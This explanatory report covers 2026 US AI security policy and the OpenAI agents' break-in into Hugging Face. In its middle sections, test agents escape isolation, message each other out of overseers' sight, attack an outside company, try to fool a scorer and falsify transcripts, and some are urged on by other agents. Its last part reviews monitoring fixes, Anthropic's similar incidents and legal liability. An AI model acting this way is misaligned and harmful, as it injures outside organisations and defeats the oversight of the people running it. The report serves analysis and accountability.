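- The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses a classified benchmark to decide whether a model's hacking abilities make it a "covered frontier model".
- A developer can ask whether a model it is working on qualifies.
- If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners".
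- The developer and the government can choose those partners together.

The 30 days come before the release to partners, so the public may wait longer. The order also says that nothing in this part authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists three ways the process could miss a dangerous model: a developer might decline to take part, the definition might be too narrow, or the review might be too short. The Hugging Face break-in suggests that timing is another problem. OpenAI's models carried out the break-in from a test environment, and a review in the last weeks before release may come after such tests.

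The order also directs the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. That covers a criminal who directs an agent at a target, but it helps less when an agent breaks in without anyone intending it, which is a matter for liability law.

Officials finished the voluntary framework in early August. On 4 August, the day of Cairncross's keynote, people briefed on White House meetings described it to reporters. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), it defines a covered model as a closed-source model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either term. Models under review would stay in high-security environments, with limits on employees' access and detailed logs of who used them. Officials from across the administration would take part in the review, so no single office would be in charge.

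The framework excludes open models, which anyone can download. That fits Cairncross's wish for the whole world to adopt American open-source AI, but it is an odd choice for security. If an open model turns out to be dangerous, nobody can recall every copy the way a company can withdraw a closed model.

The White House did not plan to publish the framework, and the order doesn't require it to (Axios, *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026). There is a reasonable case for keeping the benchmark secret, because developers could otherwise train their models to look harmless on it. It is harder to see why the definitions and procedures need to be secret too.

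### How Gold Eagle handles a flaw

The order gave the Treasury 30 days to form a clearing house for software flaws. The White House announced the clearing house, Gold Eagle, on 14 July, twelve days after the deadline, and said it was already taking in flaws. The White House (2026) says open-source partners and critical infrastructure companies built the system using the government's existing authorities and resources.

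Gold Eagle is based in the Treasury, with support from the War Department, the Department of Homeland Security and CISA. Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute helped build the intake platform. The institute also runs the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), which has coordinated disclosures for decades, and VINCE, the platform CERT/CC uses for this.

Suppose an AI company's agent finds the flaw in the invented calendar. The company reports it to Gold Eagle, whose software checks whether the flaw is real and whether someone has already reported it. If the report meets the requirements for coordinated disclosure, it then opens a case in VINCE, as Jamison (2026) explains in *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting*. CERT/CC can contact the calendar's maker privately there.

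Engineers from industry and government would then decide which flaws to deal with first and help fix them, a senior official told reporters, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*. The calendar flaw should move up the list if hospitals use the calendar. Gold Eagle is supposed to tell the hospitals once a patch exists. In July, administrators were still building a way to pass on details of flaws without leaking them.

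The clearing house also looks for flaws itself, using models such as Anthropic's Mythos, and tries to stop agencies from scanning the same software. CISA says the clearing house supplements private efforts. Most people who find flaws will probably continue to report them directly to the software's maker.

Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) quotes Katie Moussouris, who runs the disclosure consultancy Luta Security, as saying that coordinating scans "only works on the people inside the tent". Similarly, Gold Eagle can remove duplicates only among the reports it receives. Suppose two AI companies find the same 300 flaws, and each sends a random half of its reports to Gold Eagle and the rest straight to maintainers. Gold Eagle would receive both reports for only about 75 flaws, and maintainers would still get the other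 225 twice. If each company sent a random fifth of its reports, Gold Eagle would catch about 12 duplicates.

Checking reports before maintainers receive them could help more, because removing even one finder's false reports saves maintainers time. Dan Lorenc, head of the software security company Chainguard, thinks this is less necessary now that organisations are better at telling real flaws from false ones. But GitHub found that the remaining false reports take longer to reject, so overloaded maintainers would probably still welcome the help.

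Lorenc and others thought the most promising approach was to tell people which flaws matter and what to do about them. Intelligence agencies and the FBI know which industries attackers are targeting, information that maintainers usually lack. Some operators of industrial equipment can't install patches and need advice on other ways to protect it.

### What the government has not published

The launch statement named no participating companies and gave no number of flaws received or patches completed. The law firm Mayer Brown's *White House Launches Gold Eagle Initiative for Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination* (2026) notes that the government had not said how it would choose which software to test, how long findings would stay among participants, or whether a software maker could warn its own customers during that time. The government also had not said whether makers would commit to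 writing patches, or whether operators would commit to installing them.

A month after the launch, Cybersecurity Dive found that the programme's value was still unclear. The government doesn't appear to have published any results since. The law firm Wiley wrote in a September note, *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), that Gold Eagle can help keep patches from overwhelming security teams, but this describes the programme's purpose rather than anything it has done. Moussouris had urged the government to record a baseline at the start, since otherwise "nobody will ever know if this helped".

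The programme may also lack money and staff. The Congressional Research Service notes that the order relies on existing budgets and that the Treasury did not specifically request money for the clearing house for the 2027 financial year. Moussouris says that CERT/CC can't currently afford enough analysts for a programme of this size, so reports could wait weeks or months. In that case, reports would have to wait in a queue at Gold Eagle before they joined the maintainers' own queue.

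The critics also dispute who should run it. Large banks were among the first companies to use Mythos, which partly explains the Treasury's role. But Moussouris says the department has no experience of coordinating disclosures and no relationships with researchers. Alex Stamos, the chief security officer of the AI coding security company Corridor, would rather the government restored CISA's staff and its partnerships with industry, because Congress gave that agency the job. He also thinks the private sector is already coordinating well. IBM and Red Hat have started Lightwell, the Linux Foundation has Akrites, and Chainguard has Athena.

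A central store of unpatched flaws is also an attractive target, because an attacker who broke into it would learn about flaws in many companies' software at once. The government can reduce this risk by storing as little detail as possible and deleting it after a patch is out, but it hasn't said whether it does so.

### Whether voluntary sharing is enough

Tony Anscombe agreed with the panel about setting priorities, but objected in his WeLiveSecurity article that "without some form of regulation the boundaries on the use of AI remain blurred". He also thought the keynotes sounded like a party-political speech for the midterm elections, and pointed out that one of the companies praised as an example of American AI is based in London.

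Anscombe doesn't say which boundaries he means or what rules he would write, but Gold Eagle gives his objection some support. In the calendar example, the scheme doesn't require the AI company to report the flaw, the maker to fix it, or the hospital to install the patch. If any of them does nothing, the flaw stays open.

Companies may also have reasons not to report flaws. In *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub*, Pape (2026) reports a lawyer's warning that a bank that sends flaws to Gold Eagle could expose itself to regulators or lawsuits. GovCIO Media & Research's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense* quotes Shane Barney, a former security chief at a federal immigration agency, who says companies have seen little detail about how the government would protect them if they report a flaw. He wants stronger legal protection for companies that do so, and thinks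 the government needs "the carrot and the stick".

Even the voluntary system depends on legislation. A senior official told reporters that a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information made Gold Eagle possible, and that the effort would be "fundamentally challenged" if Congress let the law expire in September.

Cairncross responds to demands for regulation by arguing that a rule written for one generation of models won't work as intended for the next. The Arizona State experiment shows how such a rule could easily fail even without a new model. Suppose a law had required a government review of any model that could find more than 400 flaws in the Linux kernel. Mythos would have needed a review and the older GPT models would have been exempt, but GPT models passed 400 once the team built better workflows around them.

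The administration's own framework may have the same weakness. It also sorts models by hacking ability, and because the benchmark is classified, outsiders can't tell whether the NSA tests each model with a good harness.

Cairncross's argument is weaker against rules that set duties without mentioning what a model can do. For example, a rule could require anyone who runs an AI agent to be able to stop it and, if it breaks into an outside system, to tell that system's owner within three days. Companies would have to pay for monitoring, but the rule wouldn't need rewriting whenever a laboratory released a new model.

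The order relies on older laws of this kind. It directs prosecutors to use the main federal anti-hacking law, which dates from 1986. The 2015 information-sharing law was more than ten years old when Gold Eagle began. Both laws have lasted because they describe what people do without specifying the technology. On this evidence, Cairncross is right to be wary of fixed technical thresholds, but he hasn't shown that every binding rule would go out of date so quickly.

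### The Anthropic and OpenAI restrictions

The administration had already restricted the release of AI models before Cairncross spoke. On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's two most advanced models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, the publicly available version of Mythos 5. The Brennan Center (2026) describes the action as a chaotic ban on foreigners using Fable. Anthropic had to take both models offline and restored them on 1 July.

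On 26 June, OpenAI announced that, at the government's request, it would first release GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, and that it had told the government who they were. PYMNTS's *White House Signals Hands-On Approach to Oversight of AI Systems* cites a Politico report that OpenAI had not planned this limit and had consulted two White House offices, including Cairncross's. OpenAI said it didn't think such a process should become "the long-term default", according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026). On 8 July, news came that the administration had approved a broad launch.

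These cases led several observers to argue that the voluntary system was really a licensing system. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), published on the day of OpenAI's announcement, repeated its author's prediction, made when Trump signed the order, that the order would create "a de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime".

Adam Conner made the fullest case in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026). He accepts that no single step created a licensing system and that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. But he argues that OpenAI could hardly treat the government's request as optional after seeing what happened to Anthropic two weeks earlier, and that future developers will have seen it too. In *The Many Open Questions*, an October analysis for the legal website Lawfare,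 Conner (2026) again calls the result a de facto licensing system and notes that the public still didn't know which models it covered.

The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, opposes much of what the administration does, but the Foundation for American Innovation, on the right, had reached the same view earlier. The White House rejects that view. In July, an official there told CNBC that the government doesn't approve private companies' releases, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). The same report cites two unnamed people who said the administration was deciding which companies could use the latest models.

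Whether "licensing" is the right word depends on which features of a licence matter:

| Usual feature of licensing | US frontier models in 2026 |
|---|---|
| The law forbids release without permission | No, and the order disclaims any such requirement |
| The government can stop a release | Yes, it used export controls to withdraw two models |
| Developers wait for approval | OpenAI did with GPT-5.6 |
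| The public can read the criteria | No, the framework is unpublished and the benchmark is classified |
| A refused developer has a known way to appeal | None has been published as part of the framework |

The system therefore gives the government much of the power of a licensing authority without the published standards that usually limit one. The legal website Just Security argues that to lawfully make licensing mandatory through the order, the administration would have had to invoke an existing law or get a new one from Congress. Informal pressure avoids that obstacle, because a company that agrees to a request has little to challenge in court.

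Conner worries mainly that secrecy could hide favouritism. Outsiders could not tell, for example, if officials gave one political party's national committee early access to a model and refused the other, or held back one company's model to help a competitor. These are hypothetical examples, and Conner has no evidence that either happened. He wants Congress to give the president a clear power to restrict a dangerous model temporarily, subject to disclosure and court review.

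Case-by-case decisions are flexible, so they don't contradict Cairncross's keynote argument against prescriptive rules. But they also caused the delays he blamed on regulation, and they are harder for companies to prepare for than written rules. Anthropic's models were offline for 19 days, and OpenAI's broad launch was delayed by about 12. RANE, a risk consultancy, warned that such moves could slow American innovation and help Chinese rivals. Axios' *AI+ Government* describes a "shadow AI policy" that creates major uncertainty because companies don't know the rules in advance. PYMNTS quotes Saif Khan, a former Biden administration adviser, who called the approvals "almost vibes-based".

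Timing gives the administration a better defence. The framework wasn't due until August, so in June officials had no agreed process for handling a model that worried them. If the interventions stopped once the framework was in place, they would look more like improvisation than the start of a licensing system. Outsiders can't easily check this. The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* that the government was still withholding information about the framework in early November.

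## OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, OpenAI models under test left their isolated environment and entered Hugging Face's systems to find test answers. Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien, in *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, describe this as the first publicly verified case of AI models breaking into an uninvolved organisation's systems from start to finish on their own. They want the government's voluntary framework for reviewing models before release to apply from the moment a company starts using a model internally. The existing framework would have missed the model behind most of the break-in, because OpenAI never planned to release it.

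The test was ExploitGym, the exploit-writing benchmark that David Weston cited in his keynote. OpenAI ran the test without the safeguards it puts on its public models, to measure the most that the models could do. Two models took part in the break-in, GPT-5.6 Sol and an experimental research model, and the research model carried out nearly all of it.

### What people knew and decided

The fullest set of dates is in the technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August.

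| Date (2026) | What happened | What people at OpenAI knew and did |
|---|---|---|
| 8 to 12 May | Agents stuck on training tasks start leaving each other messages | No known response |
| About 26 May | Agents reach the internet without permission | An internal team sees this, and the messages |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert | Responders trace it to a test, and on-call staff let the run continue |
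| 4 to 5 July | The agents' traffic causes an outage | Responders find a serious compromise and shut down the affected service |
| 7 July | Cyber tests resume | Leaders of the response don't know what the messages mean |
| 11 to 13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | Nobody at OpenAI is aware of it |
| 16 to 17 July | Hugging Face discloses the break-in | OpenAI asks, as a customer, whether its own data is safe |
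| 19 July | A monitoring tool raises another alert | OpenAI investigates and starts stopping the tests |
| 20 July | Evidence from the two companies matches | OpenAI makes the link and tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI publicly says its models were involved | |

The first training tasks were impossible by accident. On 8 May, OpenAI asked an agent to complete a spreadsheet that depended on files it couldn't reach. WeLiveSecurity reports that a person had forgotten to supply one of them. The agent kept trying, and over the next few days other agents with missing files began leaving notes on a shared internal service, where agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart could read and answer them.

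OpenAI doesn't identify the internal team that noticed this in late May, or explain whom the team told.

On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged unusual scanning inside the research network, and this alert led to a more thorough investigation. Responders traced the scanning to an ExploitGym run and found, two weeks before the break-in, that the agents were using the shared service both to exchange messages and to reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff nevertheless advised that there was no need to stop the run, and OpenAI hasn't published their reasons.

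The agents continued for another week, until their traffic overloaded the service. Responders investigating the outage found that agents had gained administrator-level control of the service. They revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the weaknesses they knew about and reported one to the software's maker. But OpenAI writes that the message board and its significance "were not apparent" to the leaders of this response, although colleagues had identified the board eight days earlier. The tests resumed on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet by 00:06 UTC.

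Stopping the June run might not have prevented the break-in, since the agents that entered Hugging Face came from runs that OpenAI launched on or after 7 July. Restarting the tests is harder to defend, because by then different people at OpenAI had between them seen agents communicate without permission, reach the internet and take control of an internal service. Nobody seems to have connected these observations before the tests resumed.

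The response on 19 July was also slow. The alert came at 12:03 UTC, but OpenAI did not begin stopping the tests until 17:37. In those five and a half hours, agents read 956 entries in one of the company's stores of passwords and keys. The next day, investigators found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files. Hugging Face confirmed it had already replaced two of them after its own break-in, and the two companies realised they were probably investigating the same incident.

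### How the published accounts differ

Each time OpenAI published more, the known timeline started earlier. On 29 July, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) could start its timeline only on 9 July, using dates mostly from Hugging Face. At Black Hat on 5 August, OpenAI researcher Eric Wallace and security engineer Michael Dalton traced the events back to May. The August report then added the late-May sighting and the 27 June alert, which IANS and Tony Anscombe do not mention in their reports of the talk.

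OpenAI lists alerts on 27 June, 5 July and 19 July, so Forrester's impression from the talk that none of the activity had triggered an alert is wrong as a general statement. Anscombe heard at the same talk that the outage had alerted the team. Forrester may have meant that no alert was designed to catch agents setting up their own message board, which could well be true. Because an alarm did go off, OpenAI needed better rules for what people do next, as well as better detection.

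Press summaries of the delay also vary. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that OpenAI didn't know about the breach until a week after it happened. That is right counting from the end of the breach on 13 July, but the delay was nine days counting from the start. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* gives the time between the first problematic behaviour and OpenAI's realisation as at least a week, but it was more than ten weeks by the dates in the later report.

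Anscombe dates the restart to 8 July, a day later than OpenAI's report does, but the report's date fits better with agents being online just after midnight on 8 July. The accounts differ more importantly on how the agents resumed so quickly. Anscombe understood that they had used notes left over from before the shutdown, but according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a summary published alongside the report, rebuilding the service had cleared the message board. The agents made a new one, and OpenAI notes in the report that their model had gone through training while the old board existed.

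Responders replaced passwords and closed gaps in early July, but if OpenAI's account is right, these repairs could not have been enough, because the model had already learned to look for other gaps. In *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, a page from September, OpenAI acknowledges that it first understood the break-in mainly as a security issue and only later as a problem with how its models behaved.

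In its August technical report, OpenAI writes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", but in its August summary it writes that they "should have". With the second wording, OpenAI admits that somebody ought to have acted. The difference may matter if anyone asks a court to decide who was responsible.

Hugging Face had pressed for a fuller account. When OpenAI first disclosed its role, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, praised its collaboration, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). Four days later, he called for "radical transparency" and asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing resources to build cyber defences (ITPro, *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*). The August documents provided much of the transparency he had requested, but Forlini notes one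 important omission: the instructions OpenAI gave the agents for the test.

### What the independent reviewers found

OpenAI let three researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI under control, examine the agents' behaviour. The researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws on about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning and more than 70,000 messages and files from the message board. It concludes that roughly 1,200 agents used the board between 8 and 13 July and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

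The reviewers, who disagree with the usual explanation of the agents' motive, say the agents broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked. Within hours of setting up the new board, the agents could produce the answer to any task without solving it. They then mistakenly concluded that the scorer would check how they had got their answers, and most of their effort after that went into fooling it. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the break-in could not have improved the agents' scores.

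The technical report still describes the agents as looking for solutions online. Some were, so its account is compatible with the reviewers'. But the reviewers' finding changes what OpenAI needs to fix, because hiding the answers better would have done little to stop agents that already had them.

OpenAI's analysis helps explain why so many agents turned to cheating. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and some of those may have no solution. Those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one.

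In the summary *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood member of the team, attributes roughly 5 per cent of the activity to GPT-5.6 Sol. Greenblatt adds that agents tried to make transcripts of their work misleading, mostly to get past the automatic scorer, and rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people. In over 7 per cent of the transcripts, agents falsified some of the record, though only in small and obvious tests. Even so, such transcripts may not reliably show what an agent did.

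The reviewers had good access, but their work has limits. The transcripts were so long that the team had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that it calls "often-unreliable". METR took no payment, though it used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the text, and METR says the report notes any removal that was important to its conclusions. METR also admits that it didn't want to discourage companies from inviting outside researchers in future, and that this influenced some of its drafting and redaction decisions.

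The review's narrow scope is a more serious limit. METR had been urging independent root-cause investigations, but its agreement with OpenAI covered only the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration, and excluded the company's safeguards, investigation and planned fixes. The reviewers also did not see OpenAI's report before publication or check its claims. Their review therefore can't explain why on-call staff let the June run continue or who approved the restart. OpenAI hired the security company CrowdStrike to validate key findings, but the only public account of how OpenAI handled the early warnings is its own. In August, the company said it was still reviewing how it handled them.

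### Watershed or human failing

At Black Hat, Wallace and Dalton called the incident a "watershed moment" and urged organisations to invest in automated defence. Dalton wanted improvements in AI to help defenders more than attackers, and thought companies should use agents to find their own flaws and help respond to incidents.

The scale of the attack partly supports them. No team could have read 70,000 messages and files as they arrived. Within 36 hours of first getting data out of Hugging Face's servers, agents were collecting credentials there from four regions. One of the independent reviewers also called the attack "a major warning shot" in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, written in a personal capacity for Planned Obsolescence.

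But automated monitoring did raise an alarm on 27 June, and people then decided to let the run continue. More automation would not have helped unless it also changed that decision. OpenAI also has an interest in this reading, since it develops models for defenders and used its first statement about the incident to encourage them to apply for access (OpenAI (2026)).

Anscombe drew a different conclusion from the same talk. He called the incident "a human failing" because people had not fully defined the task's boundaries or the acceptable methods, and had no alarm for agents that created their own way to communicate. He also thought the talk disproved the idea that the attack was too fast for anyone to stop.

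The timeline best supports Anscombe's view. The late-May sighting came more than six weeks before the break-in, and people had three chances to act on what they or their colleagues had seen. Covino and colleagues also mention media reports that OpenAI was warned its training approach could lead to an incident like this. If those reports are accurate, the failure began even earlier.

Anscombe's reading is weaker on why the agents behaved as they did. He writes that OpenAI allowed agents with different tasks to cooperate, but OpenAI had meant to isolate them. Many agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. One wrote that it should not do "unauthorized real infrastructure harm" and paused, but continued after another agent on the board told it to go ahead. Others refused to join. Clearer boundaries would not have stopped every agent that had already recognised the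 attack was outside its task.

Clearer boundaries might still have stopped most of them. After the incident, OpenAI reran ExploitGym with the instructions and supporting software from its public products, and found that the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure could drop more than a hundredfold. If that applied evenly to the 700 agents in the attack, about seven would have remained. But even one may be enough, since a single agent found the first way into Hugging Face's servers and hundreds of others were using it within hours.

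"Human failing" is also vague about who failed, and at what. The on-call staff in June made a bad decision despite having fairly good information. In July, leaders made another with poor information, because nobody had told them what the company already knew. Before that, OpenAI's training had rewarded models for getting round obstacles. In one training run that contributed to the research model, agents probed their surroundings without permission more often over time. Disciplining the on-call staff would not fix the training or the failure to pass on information.

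Forrester objected to the speakers calling the behaviour an "unintended side effect" of giving agents impossible tasks. It argued that the behaviour came from the agents' incentives, tools and environment, and that the designers had not modelled it. That is a fair description of what happened in May. By 7 July, OpenAI's staff had already seen the behaviour, so much of what the agents did was foreseeable, though still unintended. Because Forrester believed that no alert had sounded, it also stressed detection and understated the decisions that followed.

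Nathan Hamiel, a research director at Kudelski Security and a member of Black Hat's review board, published *Some Thoughts on the OpenAI/HuggingFace Incident* (Hamiel, 2026) two weeks before the talk. He argued that the attack was noisy, which gives defenders a chance to notice it, and probably too expensive for many criminals to copy. He thought OpenAI's first statement read like marketing and that the incident mostly showed a need for better monitoring and design.

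Later evidence supports much of this. Hugging Face detected and stopped the attack, and most of the roughly 17,600 actions in it failed. Just studying the transcripts took METR $400,000 worth of model use, which suggests that the attack itself was expensive. However, noise helps only if somebody acts on it, and OpenAI did not. The cost is also less reassuring than it would be with criminals. An AI company routinely spends large sums on computing for tests, so the expense did not prevent this attack. Hamiel wrote before anyone outside OpenAI knew about the warnings in May and June, which make the incident look worse.

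### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI blocked ExploitGym from running on 20 July and had stopped all training and use of the research model by 25 July. It also paused one stage of training for its newest models, and its largest planned run of that kind was still on hold on 26 August. The pause was costly, but it gave staff time to secure the research systems before training stronger models.

The longer-term changes fall into four areas:

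- Isolation: OpenAI is adding separate layers of protection, so that one failure no longer gives agents a route to the internet, and is using its own models to test those layers.
- Monitoring: other AI models now read the written reasoning and actions of agents that use tools, in training and in tests, for all models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol.
- Training: OpenAI is rewarding models for stopping or asking for help when a task is broken, and teaching them to distrust instructions from unauthorised agents.
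- Incident response: OpenAI is setting clearer rules for when staff must escalate a concern, who can stop a run and who can approve a restart.

OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That warning would have been useful, but the changes to incident response address the larger failure, because people at OpenAI had first seen the behaviour more than six weeks before the break-in happened.

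The most important of these covers the most severe alerts. If the staff on duty can't establish within 30 minutes that such an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. In June, staff let the run continue because they saw no need to stop it, but under the new rule they would have needed a good reason to do so. They had none on 27 June, because they had confirmed that the activity was real.

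The rule helps only if OpenAI classes the alert as severe and a person responds. In August, OpenAI was still deciding which behaviours would count as severe, but the candidates included unauthorised coordination between agents. It was also working on a way to end tests automatically if nobody responded, which would meet Anscombe's demand for an automatic way to stop agents that misbehave.

OpenAI has since announced further steps. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from 28 September, proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before they continue this type of training on a frontier model. On 9 November, the company introduced Control Room, which its *Safety* page describes as a new way to track and stop AI workloads. This is probably the shutdown tool that OpenAI promised in August. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security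 incident* (2026) reports that by 18 November the company was monitoring all internal uses of its models that involved tools. OpenAI also accepted that isolated environments alone could not contain its most capable models.

These are OpenAI's own descriptions. An outside reviewer could test whether the isolation works, but the new rules for staff are harder to judge until another serious alert arrives during an important run.

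OpenAI's disclosure also led Anthropic to check its own tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found that Claude models had broken into the systems of three outside organisations, beginning in April. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding with the partner that supplied the test environment. The two organisations that Anthropic had managed to contact by 30 July hadn't noticed the intrusions.

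Anthropic considers these incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values, partly because the models had reason to think the targets were part of the exercise. But one model kept attacking after it recognised that its target was real. Anscombe's reading fits these cases better than it fits OpenAI's, because nobody had properly checked whether the test environment was connected to the internet. Anthropic stopped all its cyber tests on 23 July, the day it found the first signs of a problem and before it had confirmed any incident. OpenAI had published its disclosure two days earlier, which made the decision easier than the one OpenAI's on-call staff had faced in June.

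## Who answers in law when an AI agent breaks in

OpenAI has admitted that its agents entered Hugging Face's servers without permission and took data. If an employee had done the same on purpose, a prosecutor would have had a strong case. But no one has shown that anyone at OpenAI told the agents to do it or knew about it at the time. That matters a great deal in criminal law, which depends on what a person knew or intended, but less in civil law. By December 2026, both California and a New York non-profit had sued the company.

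### What a prosecutor would have to prove

The main US anti-hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer without authorisation and obtain information from it. The closest British offence is in section 1 of the Computer Misuse Act 1990. According to the law firm HSF Kramer, a person commits it by making a computer perform a function, intending to access a program or data, and knowing the access is unauthorised. The attack took place in the United States, so the British law is mainly useful as a comparison.

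| What the prosecution must prove | If an employee had done it | If agents did it undirected |
|---|---|---|
| Someone accessed a computer (US) or made one perform a function (UK) | Yes | Arguably, because OpenAI's staff started the test |
| The access was unauthorised | Yes | Yes |
| The access yielded information (US) | Yes | Yes |
| That person intended the access | Yes | Nobody identified |
| That person knew it was unauthorised (UK) | Yes | Nobody identified |

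Laurie Voss, a software developer and not a lawyer, goes through the elements of the US offence in *Did OpenAI hack Hugging Face or didn't they?* (2026) and finds the same gap. The law firm Mishcon de Reya came to a similar view in *OpenAI’s Autonomous AI Intrusion into Hugging Face* (2026). It thinks the CFAA would probably prohibit the same acts by a person, but that the law is difficult to apply here because no human operator directed them.

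One way to fill the gap is to say that the models intended the access. A court would then have to treat a model as a legal person that can be meaningfully punished. Another is to treat the agents like a dog whose owner orders it to attack. The law holds the owner responsible, but only because the owner intended the attack.

Recklessness doesn't solve the problem either. The CFAA's offences of recklessly or accidentally causing damage all require intentional access, as Voss points out. Section 3 of the British Act covers reckless damage and defines "doing an act" to include causing one, which could include running an agent. But the defendant still has to know that the act is unauthorised, and HSF Kramer doubts that the section applies to someone who didn't know the act would happen at all.

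A prosecutor could also try to build a case against the company from the warning signs that different employees saw before the tests resumed. Some American courts have let prosecutors combine what several employees knew. But courts have been much less willing to establish intent this way, and the CFAA requires intent.

Prosecutors could also argue wilful blindness, which in American law means believing that something is very probably true and deliberately avoiding finding out. OpenAI's restart of the tests looks careless, but nothing published shows that anyone suspected a coming attack on another company and chose not to look. A criminal case would probably fail on these facts.

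The few comparable cases don't help much. In 2015, a Swiss art group's shopping bot bought ten ecstasy pills on a darknet market. The police held the bot for three months and charged nobody. After one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, prosecutors declined to charge Uber, although the company had disabled the car's factory emergency braking. The safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment. Voss, who collected these cases, observes that the Hugging Face break-in has no equivalent of the safety driver.

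The gap is narrower when somebody gives an agent a task with a particular target. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) describes an Australian who asked an agent to get him into a full fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed another customer. A prosecutor could at least point to a person who wanted a place in that class, but would still have to show that he meant the agent to break in.

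### What Hugging Face could claim

A civil claim doesn't require anyone to have committed a crime. An AI agent isn't a legal person and can't be sued, so the claim has to be against people or companies connected to it. Hugging Face would have several possible claims against OpenAI and would have to prove different things for each.

The most obvious claim is negligence. Hugging Face would have to show that OpenAI owed it a duty of care and breached that duty, that the breach caused foreseeable harm, and that the law allows it to recover the loss, according to Cameron's *The five-day gap*, which draws on an analysis by the law firm Marks & Clerk.

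The evidence of a breach of duty is strong. OpenAI helped write the paper that introduced the ExploitGym benchmark, published two months before the attack. In that paper's tests, the older model GPT-5.5 reached its goal 210 times, but in 90 of those cases it used a flaw other than the one assigned. In a rerun with OpenAI's usual safety filters on, the filters blocked the model before its first action 88.2 per cent of the time, and in the other runs it never got beyond looking around. OpenAI therefore had evidence that the models strayed from their assigned route and that its filters stopped them, but it ran the July tests with the filters off.

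Voss reports that several people defend OpenAI by comparing its test to a crash test. A carmaker that removes the brakes to study a crash isn't committing a crime, and OpenAI had to remove its filters to measure what the models could do. OpenAI had also isolated the test and forbidden this conduct. The comparison is fair when applied to the filters. But a carmaker still has to keep the car off public roads, and OpenAI restarted its tests after learning that agents had already got out.

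Cameron notes that OpenAI's first statement said it expected such incidents to become more common. Any AI company whose agents break into another organisation after July 2026 will therefore struggle to argue that the break-in was unforeseeable.

The type of loss may be a bigger obstacle than any of this. Hugging Face paid for outside investigators and spent staff time rebuilding servers and replacing passwords. Courts in California and England are reluctant to award negligence damages for purely financial losses, meaning those that don't result from injury or property damage. Hugging Face would have to argue that a compromised server is damaged property, or that an exception applies.

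A claimant doesn't necessarily have to explain how the model reached its decision. Anat Lior, an assistant professor of law at Drexel University, told Axios that if a self-driving car runs a red light, a court may reasonably infer fault from that alone. The same inference seems reasonable when an AI agent breaks into a system from a supposedly sealed test environment.

Since January 2026, a California law called AB 316 has barred defendants in civil cases from arguing that the AI caused the harm on its own. They can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable or that something else caused it, and the claimant has to prove the rest of the case.

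#### Treating agents like employees

A company usually has to pay for the harm its employees do in the course of their work, even if it took reasonable care. If an OpenAI employee had broken into Hugging Face to cheat on an internal test, Hugging Face could have relied on that rule without having to prove that managers were careless.

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, argues that the rule doesn't apply to models, because they are neither people nor employees. He illustrates the rule's limits with a nightclub, which is liable for a bouncer who is too rough at the door but not for one who leaves the door to assault a romantic rival. OpenAI's agents resemble the rough bouncer more closely, since they were pursuing OpenAI's goal, though by means it had forbidden.

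Hugging Face would first have to persuade a court to extend the rule to agents. If the court did, Hugging Face would have a good chance of showing that the break-in was part of the agents' job. It would also have to show that the agents' conduct was a civil wrong, which may again raise the question of whether a model can intend anything. HSF Kramer is less definite than Weil and calls the position untested.

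#### Product liability and contract

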